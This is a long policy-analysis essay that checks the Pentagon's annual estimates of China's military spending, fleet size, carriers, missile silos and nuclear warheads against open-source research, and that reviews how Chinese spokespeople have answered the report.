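A newer claim covers only equipment spending and is harder to dismiss. On 4 December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defense consultancy, that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. According to The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement*, the consultancy found that China first moved ahead in 2022, by about $3 billion. Total US military spending was still almost three times China's in 2025, at $954 billion against $336 billion by SIPRI's estimate, but the Pentagon spends the largest part of its money on running and maintaining its existing forces.

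The consultancy estimated what equivalent equipment would cost the US military instead of converting yuan, according to its founder, Jackie Deal, cited in a Taiwanese news report by 范 (2026), *美媒：共軍軍購連3年超美 多60億美元*. The same report notes that the published data lack a full breakdown of prices by type of equipment, so readers cannot reproduce this figure either.

China reported to the United Nations that equipment made up 42.4 percent of its military spending in 2024, according to the CSIS ChinaPower Project. By this rough measure, equipment accounts for about 708 billion yuan of the official budget of 1.67 trillion yuan. That is worth $98 billion at the market rate and $76 billion at the World Bank's 2017 machinery rate. For the consultancy's figure of $158 billion to be right, a dollar would have to equal about 4.5 yuan, or China would have to be buying a lot of equipment outside the official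 budget. The consultancy may well believe both. The same equipment can therefore be valued at more than the Pentagon's roughly $152 billion or at half of it, depending on whose prices the analyst uses.

American prices are a reasonable way to measure how much hardware China gets, which a US commander would want to know, but a poor guide to what China pays. If a frigate costs three times as much in an American shipyard, the method values China's frigate at the American price, and a cost overrun in the US would raise China's estimated spending without adding a ship to its fleet. Economists usually do such comparisons both ways, also pricing American purchases at Chinese costs, because each country tends to look bigger at the other's prices. In the 2024 edition, the Department of Defense noted that models using US costs give a wider range of results than the one it published.

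During the Cold War, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated the cost of Soviet forces in both dollars and rubles. In 1976 it roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy going to defense, mainly because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more rubles than it had assumed, not because it had found more weapons. Beaver (2024), in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, recommends that the US government train economists to make the same kind of estimates for China. That would help, but outsiders would benefit only if the government also published the prices and the list of items behind the estimates. The CIA's critics could have used the same information about its Soviet estimates.

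### How many ships

For the navy, the Pentagon publishes a total that it calls the battle force. It includes aircraft carriers, submarines, major surface warships, ocean-going amphibious ships, mine warfare ships and the supply ships that support the fleet. It leaves out small patrol boats armed with anti-ship missiles, as well as the coast guard and the maritime militia. The editions from 2020 to 2024 give these figures:

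| Edition | Ships counted | Projection for 2025 | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 350 | – | – |
| 2021 | about 355 | 420 | 460 |
| 2022 | about 340 | 400 | 440 |
| 2023 | over 370 | 395 | 435 |
| 2024 | over 370 | 395 | 435 |

The 2021 forecast appears at first to have been much too high. Growing from 355 ships at the end of 2020 to 420 at the end of 2025 requires a net gain of 13 ships a year. At that rate, China would have had about 396 ships in early 2024, when the 2024 edition's coverage ends, but the Pentagon counted "over 370".

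Most of the difference, however, comes from a transfer of ships rather than from shipbuilding. Around 2021 the Chinese navy gave 22 of its older corvettes, small warships of about 1,500 tons, to the coast guard, so they no longer counted as part of the battle force. Subtracting 22 from the 2021 projections gives 398 for 2025 and 438 for 2030, almost exactly the 400 and 440 in the next edition. Subtracting 22 from the 396 ships expected for early 2024 gives 374, which fits "over 370". The Pentagon's estimate of the pace of construction was therefore about right.

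The 2023 count is harder to interpret. It is at least 30 ships higher than the year before, a big jump for one year, and the next edition repeats it unchanged. Meanwhile, the number of missile boats that the Pentagon says it leaves out fell from 85 to about 60. China may have scrapped the missing 25 or so, or the Pentagon may have reclassified some vessels. New construction could also explain much of the jump in the main count, and the fleet could have grown by up to nine more ships the following year and still been reported as "over 370". Readers can't tell from the totals which of these explanations is right.

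A short revision log would settle such questions by listing each change to an earlier figure with its cause, for example that 22 corvettes were transferred to the coast guard or that purchasing power was dropped from the spending range. The log would reveal no intelligence sources, since the ships are visible and the spending models come partly from published research. Without it, an analyst who plots the Pentagon's numbers over 20 years will mistake some changes in bookkeeping for changes in Chinese policy.

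The current forecast of 395 ships in 2025 can't yet be checked against a final count. The 2025 edition has no separate navy chapter, and the 2026 edition will be the first that could describe the fleet at the end of 2025. To reach 395 from a base in the 370s in early 2024, China would have needed to add about 12 ships a year, close to its pace since 2020 excluding the corvettes. The forecast pace after 2025 is slower, at eight ships a year, since every edition with a figure for 2030 puts it exactly 40 ships above the figure for 2025.

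A ship count gives a corvette and an 80,000-ton carrier equal weight, so it is a poor measure of how the Chinese and American fleets would compare in a fight. China has more ships, but Fravel and colleagues point out that the US Navy has more tonnage, carriers and nuclear submarines.

### Nine carriers by 2035

In the 2025 edition, the Pentagon wrote that the Chinese navy aims to build six more aircraft carriers by 2035, which would expand its carrier fleet from three to nine. The newest carrier, the *Fujian*, was launched in June 2022 and entered service in November 2025, nearly three and a half years later. In the 2021 edition, the Pentagon had expected it to be operational by 2024, about a year too early.

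If the next six carriers take as long to go from launch to service, the last must be launched by the middle of 2032 to be in service by the end of 2035. China would have to launch about one a year from 2026, whereas it launched its previous two, the *Shandong* and the *Fujian*, five years apart. Launching one a year would require building several hulls at once, probably in more than one shipyard. China has the industrial base to try. In the 2025 edition, the Department of Defense describes major new shipyards and enough capacity to build large numbers of warships, though a carrier also needs aircraft, trained pilots and escorts.

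The word "aims" describes a Chinese plan, much as "intends" did in the 2021 warhead forecast, so the Pentagon could be right about the plan even if China ends up with six carriers. A ship "produced" by 2035 might also be afloat but not yet in service, which would give the shipyards about three more years. Still, this forecast should be easier to check than the warhead projections. Carriers take years to build and are built in the open, so it should be clear by about 2030 whether nine is still possible.

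## What researchers outside government can check

Anyone who can buy satellite images can see an aircraft carrier under construction or a missile silo. In 2021, researchers used such images to find most of China's new silos before the Pentagon had published their number or location. This is the best public test so far of the Pentagon's claims about China's nuclear expansion, although it covered only silos, not warheads.

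### The silo fields of 2021

Officials made the general claim first. In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, and the Pentagon repeated the forecast in the 2020 edition of its report. Kristensen and Korda (2021), who track nuclear forces for the Federation of American Scientists, complained that officials had given the public no details to support it. *Chinese ICBM Silos* (Lewis and Eveleth 2021) noted that the Pentagon had written only that China appeared to be considering silos for its new DF-41 missile.

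Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, found the first silo field in June 2021, near Yumen in Gansu province. He used images from Planet, a company whose satellites were photographing the area almost daily at a resolution of three meters. That is too coarse to identify a missile, but Chinese crews cover silo pits with shelters about 70 meters across, which span more than 20 pixels. Researchers already knew these shelters from Jilantai, a missile training site where silo parts had lain in the open beside them. Sharper commercial images cover only about 30 square miles each, and the Yumen field covers about 700, so it would have been very hard to find with them.

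Warrick (2021), in *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos*, first reported the silos in The Washington Post on 30 June and gave a count of 119. Lewis and Eveleth counted 120. They first thought construction began after February 2021, but corrected the date after older images showed work as early as March 2020. A Pentagon spokesman declined to discuss the images. He said only that officials had already raised concerns about Chinese silos and expected China's nuclear capabilities to "double or more" over the next decade.

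On 26 July the Federation announced a second field, of about 110 silos, near Hami in Xinjiang. Matt Korda had spotted it, again in Planet's images, according to Shephard's *China splurges on yet more missile silos*. The third announcement, on 12 August, came from inside the US government. Rod Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research unit, had found 29 probable silo sites near Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia. *PLA Likely Begins Construction of an Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silo Site* relies on European Space Agency images taken between 16 May and 9 August, so outsiders could repeat Lee's work.

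That same day Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, advised people who enjoy looking at satellite images of China to "keep looking". TWZ's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* called it curious that the Pentagon had released no images of its own. Pentagon officials mentioned a third field but not its location, according to The Washington Times (2021). The next edition of the China report, which gave a much higher warhead projection for 2030, appeared in November.

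Outsiders were therefore the first to publish the evidence, but the US government may already have known. Work at Yumen had been under way for 15 months when Warrick's story appeared, and US spy satellites are much sharper than Planet's. Richard's advice also sounds as if he knew there was more to find. The Pentagon may have been happy to let outsiders make its case, since they could do so without revealing any of its secrets.

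Researchers could tell from the silos that China was planning something big, but not how many missiles it would buy. Jeffrey Lewis, who analyzed the Yumen images with Eveleth, leaned strongly toward a "shell game", in which China would move a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker had to target all of them. The United States once planned a similar system, with 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. At that ratio, the 120 silos at Yumen would hold about five missiles. Eveleth was neutral, while Kristensen and Korda asked why a shell game would need more than one field. If the Pentagon is right that China has since loaded more than 100 of the silos, the extreme version of Lewis's theory is wrong, but the Pentagon's evidence that they are loaded is classified.

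Even the number of silos took time to establish. The third field grew from 29 silos to 90, bringing the total for the three fields to 320. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) quotes Richard as saying in 2022 that there were at least 360. He had earlier said the first two fields had nearly 120 silos each, so he may have multiplied 120 by three.

### How the Nuclear Notebook reaches 620

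The best-known outside estimate of China's arsenal comes from the Nuclear Notebook, a column that the Federation's researchers write for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In July 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads. The researchers combine satellite images with official statements, parade videos, news reports and private conversations with officials.

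The researchers start with launchers because satellites can see the garages, roads and launch pads a missile brigade needs, while nearly all of China's warheads are in storage, out of view. They estimate the number of launchers of each type, multiply it by the number of warheads they think each launcher has, and add an allowance for warheads made for missiles not yet in service.

The researchers count 84 warheads for the mobile DF-41. The garages at its bases suggest about 28 launchers, and each missile can carry up to three warheads. If China gave each missile a single warhead to extend its range, the total would be 28. The number of launchers comes largely from images, while the number of warheads per missile is the researchers' own estimate, which the Pentagon later appeared to support.

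The table groups the entries from the July 2026 Notebook and the previous one, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025).

| Warheads for | March 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DF-26 intermediate-range missiles | 100 | 100 |
| DF-5 liquid-fuel ICBMs | 66 | 71 |
| mobile ICBMs | 180 | 188 |
| submarine missiles | 72 | 72 |
| bomber missiles | 20 | 20 |
| ICBMs in the three new silo fields | 30 | 150 |
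| missiles not yet in service | 132 | 19 |
| Total | 600 | 620 |

The first five rows add up to 451 warheads for 2026, well short of the Pentagon's "low 600s". Kristensen and colleagues acknowledge that they can match the official figure from the forces they can observe only by assigning a large number of warheads, up to 160, to the new silos. Their total includes those warheads and so agrees with the Pentagon's.

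The last two rows before the total, for example, add up to 162 warheads in 2025 and 169 in 2026, but most of these warheads shifted from the row for missiles not yet in service to the row for missiles in silos. Between the two Notebooks, the Pentagon announced that more than 100 silos were probably loaded, which the researchers could not confirm from images.

The researchers could have filled the gap in other ways, so the same total is compatible with quite different arsenals. The DF-26 can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and they assume that only 100 of its launchers have a nuclear role. In 2025 they noted that assigning one warhead to each of the 250 launchers then reported would bring the total to just over 600, without counting warheads for future missiles, but they thought this was too many for a missile with two roles. Assigning several warheads to each submarine missile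 would also help close the gap.

### Why agreement proves little

Independent researchers' estimate of "about 620" warheads mostly doesn't confirm the Pentagon's total in the "low 600s", although the two figures are close. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024*, estimated roughly 500 warheads three months after the Pentagon had reported over 500. They raised their estimate to 600 three months after the Pentagon reported over 600.

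The Pentagon's figure is for the end of 2024, and the Notebook's is for July 2026. If China were adding the roughly 67 warheads a year needed to reach the Pentagon's forecast for 2030, it would have had about 700 by July 2026. The researchers call that growth potentially feasible but have not added it to their total, so their 620 is better read as the last official figure carried forward than as a measurement of the arsenal in 2026.

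Kristensen and Korda warn of a "cyclical echo chamber effect", in which government and private reports build on each other's estimates, sometimes without readers knowing it. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that estimates military spending, also publishes warhead counts in its yearbook, but these are not an independent check, because Kristensen and Korda have also written its chapters on nuclear forces. A journalist who cites the Pentagon, the Federation and SIPRI may therefore be relying on a single source for the total.

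Outside researchers have not always followed the official number. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) reports that SIPRI estimated 350 Chinese warheads in June 2021, up from 320 a year earlier, while the Pentagon's latest figure was in the low 200s. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. But if the outside estimates were roughly right, part of the jump to "over 400" in the Pentagon's 2022 edition came from correcting an earlier undercount rather than from new Chinese warheads.

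### The 3,000 warheads in the tunnels

Independent research can also be inaccurate. In 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, suggested that China might be hiding up to 3,000 warheads, more than ten times the usual estimate, in some 3,000 miles of tunnels. Twenty students had translated one and a half million Chinese characters for the project, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

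The critics accepted that China had a lot of tunnels, but the length of a tunnel gives little evidence of how many warheads are inside. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2011) argued that Beijing might well dig on that scale to protect a small arsenal because it so feared a first strike. Zhang reached a similar view in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*.

The strongest objection was that China had too little plutonium. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, calculated that 3,000 modern warheads would need 9 to 12 tons of it. China had about 1.8 tons, enough for 450 to 600 warheads. The 3,000 warheads would also need 45 to 75 tons of enriched uranium, and China had about 16. Karber's study had counted short-range missiles that Kristensen considered conventional. It had also identified a valley near Kunming as a base for DF-31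 missiles, but Kristensen laid an outline of the DF-31's launch truck over the satellite image and found the roads and tunnel entrances too narrow.

Lewis and Gregory Kulacki, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, then traced where the warhead numbers came from. Karber had cited Chinese blog posts, which led back to a 1995 discussion on Usenet, an early internet forum, where a mathematics professor had summarized a Hong Kong magazine article from memory. Kulacki went to Hong Kong and found the article. Its figures closely resembled those in a 1986 article by an American, Bradley Hahn, as Lewis recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011). The supposedly Chinese evidence was apparently a 25-year-old American estimate. Karber revised the slides but still labeled one figure as Chinese data from 1995. Kulacki (2011), in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue*, pointed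 out that the newly cited post credited the same magazine in its first sentence.

The critics were right to reject the estimate of 3,000 warheads but too confident that China's arsenal would stay small. Lewis thought China's plutonium would support "probably no more than 375" warheads, with 700 as an extreme upper limit. Kristensen did not expect a vast expansion. By current estimates, China has more than 375 warheads and is approaching 700.

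China's plutonium supply is still one of the few independent checks on the Pentagon's warhead totals. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimated in 2023 that China had about 2.9 tons available for weapons. At the 3 to 4 kilograms per warhead that Kristensen's calculation implies, that is enough for about 725 to 970 warheads. This would easily cover a stockpile in the low 600s, but more than 1,000 by 2030 would be tight. However, the outside estimate of China's plutonium rose by about 60 percent between 2011 and 2023, although China is thought to have produced little in that time. The limit is therefore good enough to rule out 3,000 warheads but too uncertain to distinguish 500 from 700.

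### What satellites show, and what they miss

Silos, ships and reactors are the easiest of the report's subjects to check. On 8 March 2026, for example, satellite images showed four of China's six ballistic missile submarines at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard. The Pentagon had written in 2022 that the submarines conducted "near-continuous" patrols. One day with the whole fleet in port doesn't refute that, but it does show that the patrols were not fully continuous.

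Outsiders can also have more recent information than the report. In the 2025 edition, the Pentagon wrote that the first of the two breeder reactors at Xiapu was probably still in testing. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, wrote that recent images suggested it might already be operating. An image of steam over a cooling tower can show that a reactor is running, but not whether its plutonium will go into weapons, and China says the reactors are civilian.

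Some visible objects are hard to identify. In July 2026, TWZ's *Mysterious Rectangle ‘Silos’ Spotted At Sprawling Chinese Missile Test Base* described new hardened structures with retractable roofs at Jilantai. The purpose of the structures was unclear.

The claim about loaded silos is harder to check. Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images from several companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields. How much this counts against the claim depends on the chance of catching any one loading. If the chance is 5 percent, the researchers would almost certainly have seen at least one of a hundred loadings, but if it is 1 percent, they would have missed all hundred more than a third of the time. The true chance may well be that low, because Chinese crews can work at night or when they know that no satellite is overhead. The lack of sightings is therefore only mild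 evidence against the claim. Korda suggests that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications.

The images fit the Pentagon's account of faulty silo lids somewhat better. In April and May 2024, more than 30 silos at Yumen had camouflage covers that were too low for loading missiles but suitable for repairs. The researchers connected the covers with the lids because US intelligence on the problem had already leaked, so their finding supports the Pentagon's account but is not fully independent of it.

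Researchers outside government can see only part of China's warhead production. *China expands nuclear warhead manufacturing capacity, research finds* (2025), The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of a December 2025 Washington Post story, drew on a study of about half a dozen sites by the research groups Open Nuclear Network in Vienna and VERTIC in London. At Pingtong in Sichuan, where China is thought to make the plutonium cores of its warheads, new fencing had more than doubled the secured area within five years, and construction was under way in at least ten places. At Zitong, which probably makes the high explosives that set off the cores, the analysts found a new 430,000-square-foot building where workers could assemble and prepare warhead components.

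Renny Babiarz, who led the analysis, concluded that China had become better able to produce warheads, but said the expansion could be for modernizing old warheads instead of adding new ones. The analysis also relied partly on earlier US government assessments to identify the sites. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organization, has studied the same production chain using Chinese government documents and company websites, which gives outsiders a starting point that does not come from the US government.

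Readers mostly have to trust the Pentagon on the explosive power of China's warheads. The Pentagon wrote in the 2025 edition that China is probably pursuing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, but satellite images cannot show a warhead's yield. Seismic stations can detect nuclear tests, but they may miss small ones. In February 2026 a US official accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The organization that monitors the test-ban treaty confirmed two small seismic events near China's test site that day, but both were far below 500 tons of explosive power, the level at which its network can identify events consistent with a nuclear test. It could not determine their cause, and Norwegian seismologists could not rule out a small earthquake. US officials have released no further evidence.

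Readiness is almost as hard to judge, because a photograph of a missile brigade doesn't show whether its crews are competent. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, instead interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and other countries who had encountered the PLA at sea, in the air or on land. The study lists falsified training certificates among the ways corruption could weaken the PLA in a war. Such interviews are useful evidence of how Chinese crews behave in encounters, but most of the interviewees are anonymous and work for governments that see China as a rival.

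China's intentions are the hardest thing to check. In 2021 Kristensen and Korda listed eight possible reasons for the silos, from surviving a first strike to national prestige, and the images fit all of them. The Pentagon infers from the silos and from new early-warning satellites that China intends to be able to launch its missiles before incoming ones hit. Kristensen and colleagues answer that China may just want to be able to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis, without necessarily launching on warning. The two sides agree on nearly all the visible facts in this dispute, so more images are unlikely to settle it.

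## How the Chinese government responds

Chinese officials know how many of the country's silos hold missiles, and reporters ask the government about the Pentagon's figures almost every year. The foreign ministry answers at its regular press briefings, and the defense ministry issues statements or holds press conferences. In the published accounts of official replies to 13 editions between 2002 and 2025, no spokesperson gave an alternative count of Chinese warheads, missiles or ships. Readers therefore can't assume that a figure is probably right because Chinese officials haven't corrected it.

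Chinese government spokespeople answer the report in five ways. They can defend China's motives, usually by calling its policy defensive and repeating its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They can also reject the report in general terms, accuse the United States of something in return, deny a specific claim, or give a different figure.

| Edition | Who replied | Kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
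| 2002 | Kong Quan, foreign ministry | motive, specific claim (spending) |
| 2003 | foreign ministry | motive, general rejection, counter-accusation |
| 2005 | Yang Jiechi, vice foreign minister | general rejection, counter-accusation |
| 2009 | Qin Gang, foreign ministry | general rejection |
| 2011 | Yang Yujun, defense ministry | general rejection |
| 2014 | Hong Lei, foreign ministry | general rejection |
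| 2018 | Lu Kang, foreign ministry; defense ministry | motive, general rejection, specific claim (bomber training) |
| 2020 | Hua Chunying, foreign ministry; Wu Qian, defense ministry | motive, general rejection, counter-accusation |
| 2021 | Wang Wenbin, foreign ministry | motive, general rejection, counter-accusation |
| 2022 | Zhao Lijian, foreign ministry; defense ministry | motive, general rejection, counter-accusation |
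| 2023 | Mao Ning, foreign ministry; Wu Qian, defense ministry | motive, general rejection, counter-accusation |
| 2024 | Lin Jian, foreign ministry; Zhang Xiaogang, defense ministry | motive, general rejection, counter-accusation |
| 2025 | Lin Jian, foreign ministry; Zhang Xiaogang, defense ministry | motive, general rejection, counter-accusation, specific claim (India) |

None of the replies in the table included an alternative to the Pentagon's figures. News reports carried only a sentence or two of some replies, so they could have omitted a detail. UPI (2011) quoted little more than Yang Yujun's charge that the Pentagon had "severely distorted the facts", and Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. report on Chinese military* (2014) led with Hong Lei's "firm opposition". But if a spokesperson had corrected the Pentagon's figures, news reports would have put that in the headline.

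### Accusations and denials

Beijing's accusations against Washington have changed over the years. In 2003 the foreign ministry complained that a few people in the United States were exaggerating China's power and spending to find an excuse to sell advanced weapons to Taiwan (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2003). Sun (2005) reports in *US report on China's military rejected* that Yang Jiechi made much the same charge two years later, when he summoned David Sedney, the acting head of the US embassy. By the 2020s Beijing was saying that the report was meant to justify new American nuclear weapons.

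The defense ministry raises a wider range of issues. In 2020 its first statement called the report "extremely erroneous" and promised a further response, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. report on Chinese military* (2020). Eleven days later Wu Qian rejected the Pentagon's account of Chinese spending and nuclear policy without giving a figure for either, and brought up the wars in Iraq, Syria and Libya (CGTN's *China lodges solemn representations with U.S. for its report on Chinese military*, 2020). In 2023, PBS reported, Wu complained about American cluster bombs in Ukraine and munitions for Israel, complaints that, justified or not, have no bearing on how many warheads China has.

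The protests seem to have little practical effect. In 2009, Qin Gang told the United States to stop releasing the report "to prevent further damage" to relations, according to SHINE's *China hits Pentagon report on its military*, but the Pentagon kept publishing it. In December 2024, Zhang Xiaogang accused Washington of fabrication and then expressed hope for pragmatic cooperation between the two militaries, according to Global Times' *China's defense ministry slams Pentagon report on China's military development as deceptive* (2024).

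The Chinese government rarely denies specific claims, and none of its denials concerns a count of weapons. In 2018 the Pentagon wrote that Chinese bombers were likely training for strikes on US and allied targets. The defense ministry called this "pure guesswork", according to NDTV's *Pure Guesswork* (2018), and AFP's *China rejects 'irresponsible' Pentagon report on bombers* (2018) reported that Lu Kang said it disregarded the facts. The Southeast Missourian reported that in 2002 Kong Quan said China had the lowest defense budget of any major country, while the Pentagon thought real spending might reach $80 billion. A spokesperson can deny an intention, or compare an already public budget with those of other countries, without releasing new information.

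An article in the PLA's newspaper came closest to offering a competing figure. The Pentagon had written in 2003 that China's military spending the year before could be as high as $65 billion, compared with the published $20 billion. In *When Nothing is Amiss in the World, Why Disturb It?*, Zhan (2003) responded with the official budget of 169.4 billion yuan, or 1.6 percent of gross national product. Zhan calculated that spending $65 billion would take 5.4 percent of gross national product and 29 percent of government revenue, and argued that no country could bear such a burden.

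The arithmetic is about right. At the exchange rate of the time, 8.28 yuan per dollar, $65 billion was 538 billion yuan, or 3.2 times the official budget, and 3.2 times 1.6 percent is 5.1 percent. But countries can bear such a burden, since the United States spent more than 5.4 percent of its output on defense for most of the Cold War. Zhan also quoted the Pentagon's main argument, that most spending on modernization lay outside the official budget, but didn't say whether it was true, and repeating the official budget doesn't show what it leaves out.

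Still, Zhan may have been right that $65 billion was too high, because the Pentagon's estimates have since moved much closer to the official budget.

### Asked outright about 1,500 warheads

The ministries' silence was clearest on 30 November 2022, when an AFP reporter asked Zhao Lijian about the Pentagon's newly published projection that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. The reporter asked whether the figure was accurate and whether China planned to have that many. In the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on November 30, 2022* (2022), Zhao neither gave a number nor denied the Pentagon's. He accused Washington of looking for a pretext to expand its own arsenal and said China kept its nuclear capabilities at the minimum that national security required. When Mao Ning took a question about the forecast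 for 2030 a year later, Hong Kong Free Press (2023) noted that the ministry "did not outright deny the numbers".

Reuters, which had seen a draft of the new edition, asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian on 23 December 2025 about its claims that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields and had no desire for arms control talks. Lin claimed not to know the draft, called it a familiar story and urged the United States to make a "drastic and substantive cut" to its nuclear arsenal, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 23, 2025* (2025). Lin also said that China maintained dialogue with various parties about disarmament, but neither confirmed nor denied the claim about the silos. The Edge Singapore noted that Lin did not comment directly on the details.

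Two days later the final text was public, so the ministry could no longer say it was unfamiliar with the report. The only question about it at Lin's briefing came from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and concerned India. The Pentagon had written that China probably wanted to use calmer relations on the Indian border to keep India from moving closer to the United States. Lin called such comments groundless (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 25, 2025*, 2025). On the same day, defense ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang accused the Pentagon of maliciously distorting China's defense policy. Xinhua's *Defense ministry denounces US report hyping 'China military threat'* (2025) quotes nothing from him about silos or warheads.

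These non-denials don't confirm the figures. If a government denied only false figures, its silence would confirm the true ones, so to keep its count secret it has to leave false figures undenied too. The US Navy follows the same rule when reporters ask whether a particular ship is carrying nuclear weapons. Zhao would have had reason to give the same answer whether China was planning 900 warheads, 1,500 or 3,000.

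The claim about the minimum is no more informative. Wang Wenbin made it in 2021, Zhao in 2022 and Lin in 2025, while the Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads rose from the low 200s to the low 600s. Either the Pentagon is badly wrong or the minimum has roughly tripled. It may well have, because China needs more missiles to be sure it can retaliate if American missile defenses improve. Wang complained about those defenses in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on November 4, 2021* (2021). But Beijing has never explained how it calculates the minimum, so no number of warheads could contradict the claim.

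Chinese officials do quote outside estimates of other countries' arsenals. Wang told the same briefing that the United States had 5,550 warheads, citing international think tanks. SIPRI had published that figure alongside an estimate of 350 for China, which Wang left out. *US applies double standards on nuclear issue* (2024), from China's Ministry of National Defense, gives SIPRI's world total of 12,121 warheads, which includes about 500 for China. Quoting the total doesn't commit the ministry to SIPRI's estimate for China, but it suggests that Beijing finds SIPRI's method respectable.

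### The case for keeping the numbers secret

The Chinese government's silence about its weapons is easier to defend than its spokespeople make it seem. Hua Chunying came closest to a defense in September 2020, when AFP asked about the Pentagon's forecast that China would double its stockpile. She replied that China's strategic intentions were transparent and its military far weaker than America's, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on September 2, 2020* (2020). On this view, a country should explain its intentions to others but need not disclose what weapons it has.

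The strategic argument for hiding the size of an arsenal is strong when the arsenal is small. Suppose a country has 100 missiles that can reach the United States, and an attacker expects to destroy 95 percent of the missiles it can locate. If the attacker has located them all, five survive, and American interceptors might stop those. If there may be 20 more it hasn't found, the attack becomes far too risky. A published total would remove the doubt, because the attacker would know how many missiles it hadn't found. The United States keeps hundreds of warheads on submarines at sea, where an attacker can't find them, so it loses much less by publishing a total.

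Western governments have also used this reasoning. Britain announced a ceiling of 225 warheads in 2010, but in 2021 it stopped publishing the size of its operational stockpile, calling this deliberate ambiguity.

The argument for secrecy weakens as an arsenal grows. Twenty hidden missiles matter much less to a country with several hundred than to one with 100, and commercial satellite images already show the silos. *Pentagon*, from the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, quotes an American defense official who in 2022 called the Chinese buildup "too substantial to keep under wraps".

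Chinese officials also argue that the country with the larger arsenal should act first. In October 2021 the US government put its own stockpile at 3,750 warheads, about six times the Pentagon's current estimate for China. (Wang's 5,550 includes retired warheads waiting for dismantlement.) A freeze at present levels would lock in that advantage, so China has little reason to negotiate one. But a country can disclose the size of its arsenal without cutting it, and the United States disclosed first, although the first Trump administration stopped publishing the total and the Biden administration resumed. Washington has also cut its stockpile by nearly 90 percent since 1967. Lin wanted further cuts that would "create conditions" for other nuclear powers to join in, but didn't say how low the American number would have to go, so nobody can tell when those conditions have been met.

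The complaint that the Pentagon is an interested party is harder to dismiss, because the Pentagon asks Congress for money to counter the forces it counts. Zhang accused it in 2024 of seeking excuses for America's own military development. That interest is a good reason to check the Pentagon's figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and researchers with no stake in its budget independently found most of the silos.

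Some of the evidence for the accusation is also weak. Zhan suspected coordination in 2003 because the White House reaffirmed its commitment to sell arms to Taiwan just after the report came out. But the commitment dates from a 1979 law, and Congress requires the report every year, so a reaffirmation and a report were bound to coincide from time to time.

Chinese commentators outside the ministries sometimes go into more detail. Ruan Zongze, of a research institute under the foreign ministry, told China Daily (2006) that the report's figures were doubtful because they came mostly from American research institutions and not from Chinese official documents. This complaint is fair about spending but not about warheads, since there are no official documents on warheads. Zhan conceded that military spending had risen in recent years, though from a low level, and that China was buying advanced weapons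 abroad. He therefore disputed the size of the buildup and the danger it posed, but only partly its direction.

More recently, the Shanghai Information Office's *How to view the contradictory narrative in the Pentagon's report* (2025), a commentary on a Shanghai government website, treated the 2025 edition mainly as a clue to American policy. It contrasted the report's alarm about a "historic" Chinese buildup with the preface's praise for the state of US–China relations. The report does contain that contrast, and an American reader could have pointed it out too.

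### What Washington says secrecy costs

The United States answers that Chinese secrecy forces other countries to plan for the worst. A US commander who thinks China has 600 warheads but can't rule out 900 has to prepare for 900. If that is right, Chinese secrecy causes part of the American buildup that Chinese spokespeople condemn. The Pentagon used the 2007 edition to call for greater transparency about China's military planning, and the Communist Party's newspaper called that edition "slanderous", according to *Chinese media attack Pentagon report, 2007* (Dickie, 2007).

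In 2022 the Pentagon complained that Beijing had not made clear how it planned to use a larger nuclear arsenal. China's defense ministry replied that China would not use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", according to the Associated Press' *China blasts U.S. report, reiterates 'no 1st use' nuke policy* (2022). Promises about intentions don't make up for the missing information, since a government can quickly drop them.

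Chinese officers have not always kept to that line. In July 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a general and dean at China's National Defense University, told reporters that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the Americans aimed missiles and guided munitions at targets on its territory. The foreign ministry first indicated that this was a personal view. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defense secretary, publicly questioned how far the government shared it, according to the Arms Control Association. American planners can't safely ignore the remark, although one general's statement doesn't prove that the official policy is a sham.

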